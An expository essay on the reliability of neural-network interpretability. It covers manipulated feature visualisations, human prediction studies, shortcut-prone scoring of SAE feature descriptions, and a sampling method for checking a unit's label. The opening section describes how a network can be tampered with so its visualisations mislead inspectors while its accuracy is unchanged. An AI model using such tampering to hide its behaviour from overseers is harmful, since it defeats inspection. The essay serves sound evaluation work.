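Feature visualisation creates images that activate a unit more strongly than any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter these images almost at will without changing how the network classifies photographs.

One demonstration added a new unit to InceptionV1 and connected it to a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The new unit copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and a unit for doughnuts when the input is synthetic. Feature visualisation starts from random noise, so the classifier classifies the image as synthetic throughout, and the optimiser produces a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

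Another method needs no classifier, because synthetic images push activations far above the levels photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added filters that output zero at ordinary activation levels and dominate at extreme ones. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Few networks will have been tampered with in this way, so the researchers also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared its activations in each layer with those of photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, so the activations for a synthetic cat were no closer to those for a photographed cat than the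 activations for a photographed aeroplane were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The network evidently processes synthetic images and photographs in largely different ways, even when it assigns them to the same class.

This test used images made for the final class units. The icons in an activation atlas are made to match a vector in a hidden layer, so they might do better or worse on it. A developer could find out by comparing each icon's activations in earlier layers with those of the photographs in its cell, if the atlas included a record of which photographs those were.

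Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a unit's extremes are little help in predicting the rest of its behaviour. Suppose a rule predicts a network's response to new images from its highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. For any such rule, there is a network with the same extremes on which the rule's worst error is at least as large as that of always guessing the midpoint of those two values. This result covers the worst case, so real units may be more predictable. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. They also advise combining it with dataset examples, although people can manipulate those too.

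### Whether people can predict a unit's response

A good explanation of a unit should help people predict its response to an image they haven't seen. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether examples do this for units from InceptionV1. Participants studied examples for a unit, then tried to tell which of two new photographs activated it very strongly and which very weakly.

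Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as examples and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than other participants.

When participants saw only one image that strongly activated the unit, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. An activation atlas shows one synthetic icon per cell, so it may help readers less than they would expect from the attractive pictures. The comparison is only approximate, because an icon represents an average vector instead of one unit.

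Defenders of synthetic images could reply that photographs show which things occur together, while an optimised image isolates what causes the activation. For instance, a photograph that activates a unit for dogs' eyes nearly always contains the whole face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked them which copy activated the unit more strongly.

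Without any examples, participants were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object is usually what matters. Synthetic images raised this to only about 67%, and photographs did about as well. So synthetic images did not show their supposed advantage over photographs, even in a task designed to reveal it.

The high scores in the 2020 experiment also depended on the test being easy, because the two photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the experiment with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Participants who saw photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time on the easy test. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

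For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same examples but chose less extreme test images, starting with the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units that people understood best on the easy test were not reliably the ones they understood on the harder tests. A user who sees ten matching photographs for a unit may thus understand only its most extreme responses, which are a tiny share of the total.

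### How researchers score automatic descriptions

Language models now write most descriptions of SAE features, and researchers usually score these descriptions by prediction too. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines a process in which a model reads texts from across a feature's range of activations and describes the feature in about 10 to 20 tokens. The model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will fire in other text.

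There are three common tests:

- In simulation, the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values.
- In detection, the model reads a snippet and says whether it contains what the description mentions. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, a system using this test and open models cut costs by a factor of about 150 compared with the original simulation method.
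- In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet have marks, and the model says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active examples accepted and the share of inactive examples rejected. On a test with 20 active and 5 inactive examples, a model that always answers "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

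A high score can still come from clues that have nothing to do with the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. The active examples were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the text or the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Language models given the description averaged 0.838.

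Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in the inactive examples had been in random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969, wherever they were.

The language models rarely followed the position of the mark in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer, so these results don't show that they relied on it. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret as evidence for a description when a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

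OpenAI's older simulation data have a similar flaw, because the files list each unit's most activating texts first. A rule that predicted activity in the first five texts had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which gives the rule some advantage.

Chen addresses this by cutting the text at random places and repeating the test with descriptions of other features. On 49 features, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations given the right descriptions and 0.013 given the wrong ones. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation.

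Chen also cites two evaluations from 2026. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders get high scores on the usual measures even when the underlying language model has random weights. Van der Ben and colleagues found that settings such as the text collection and the choice of examples changed the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. A score of 0.8 from one project and 0.7 from another may therefore be no evidence of which descriptions are better.

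### Checking one unit

To check a unit's label, a user needs examples that could contradict it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a good method for choosing them. For each feature, a language model writes a description from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A different language model then tests the description on separate articles, using up to 50 active examples from across the four quarters and 50 random inactive ones. A harder version of the test uses inactive examples on which a feature with a similar direction fires.

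The same approach works for people and photographs. Suppose a tool puts a unit in a group called "dog face", and the ten images it displays all show dogs' faces. A checker could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a fit before looking at any new images. Here, an image fits if a dog's face is visible.
2. Sort the images that activate the unit into four equal groups by activation and draw 20 at random from each.
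3. Draw 20 random images that don't activate the unit.
4. Draw 20 near misses, which are images that strongly activate another unit in the group but don't activate this one.
5. Mix all 120 images and judge them without seeing the activations. Show whole images, since a crop around the strongest activation could give the answer away, as in Chen's example.

An active image contradicts the label if it doesn't show a dog's face, and an inactive one contradicts it if it does. A tool that stores only each unit's top images cannot supply these samples, so the checker would need the fuller record or would have to run the network again. The results might look like this:

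| Source of the 20 images | Images that contradict the label | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter of activations | 0 | 14% |
| Second quarter | 4 | 40% |
| Third quarter | 11 | 74% |
| Lowest quarter | 16 | 93% |
| Inactive, random | 1 | 22% |
| Inactive, near misses | 7 | 56% |

The last column shows how much a small sample leaves open. If the true error rate is p, the probability of drawing n random images without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

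p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 images, p is about 14%, so the true error rate could be as high as about one in seven even if none of the 20 is an error. For ten images without an error, the limit is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. In the other rows, the limit is likewise the error rate that would produce so few errors only 5% of the time. These limits don't apply to the ten images that the tool displayed, because it chose them for their high activations. All ten could fit the label even if it were wrong for most other images.

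In this example, the label fits 49 of the 80 active images, or 61%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Because the four groups are the same size, 61% is also an estimate for all the images that activate the unit. If weak activations matter less for the user's purpose, the results for the four groups should stay separate.

The inactive images show how many dogs' faces the unit misses. Suppose the unit is active on 20% of all images. Active images with a dog's face would make up about 12% of the dataset (61% of 20%), and inactive ones about 4% (5% of the remaining 80%), so the unit would be active on about three-quarters of the images with dogs' faces. But if 22% of inactive images had a dog's face, which is consistent with the sample, the unit would be active on only about 41% of images with dogs' faces. A checker who cares about missed cases should draw many more inactive images.

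Near misses can help improve the label. If the seven that contradict it all show dogs in profile, "dog's face from the front" would be a better label. The checker should then test the new label on new images, because it will already fit the images it was based on.

The check also needs a second dataset, such as snapshots taken at home. Suppose seven of the 20 images sampled from its highest quarter show teddy bears instead of dogs, compared with none in the original dataset. If the error rates were the same, all seven errors would fall in the second sample only about 0.4% of the time. The unit probably responds to something broader, such as a furry face with dark eyes, and the original dataset happened to contain few teddy bears.

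To test the group's name, the checker would have to sample more than one unit. The checker could draw random pairs, each with one unit from the group and one image that activates it, and use the same formula to get an estimate for the whole group. The tool could display the result beside the name, for example "dog face: fits 47 of 60 random activations, ImageNet photographs".
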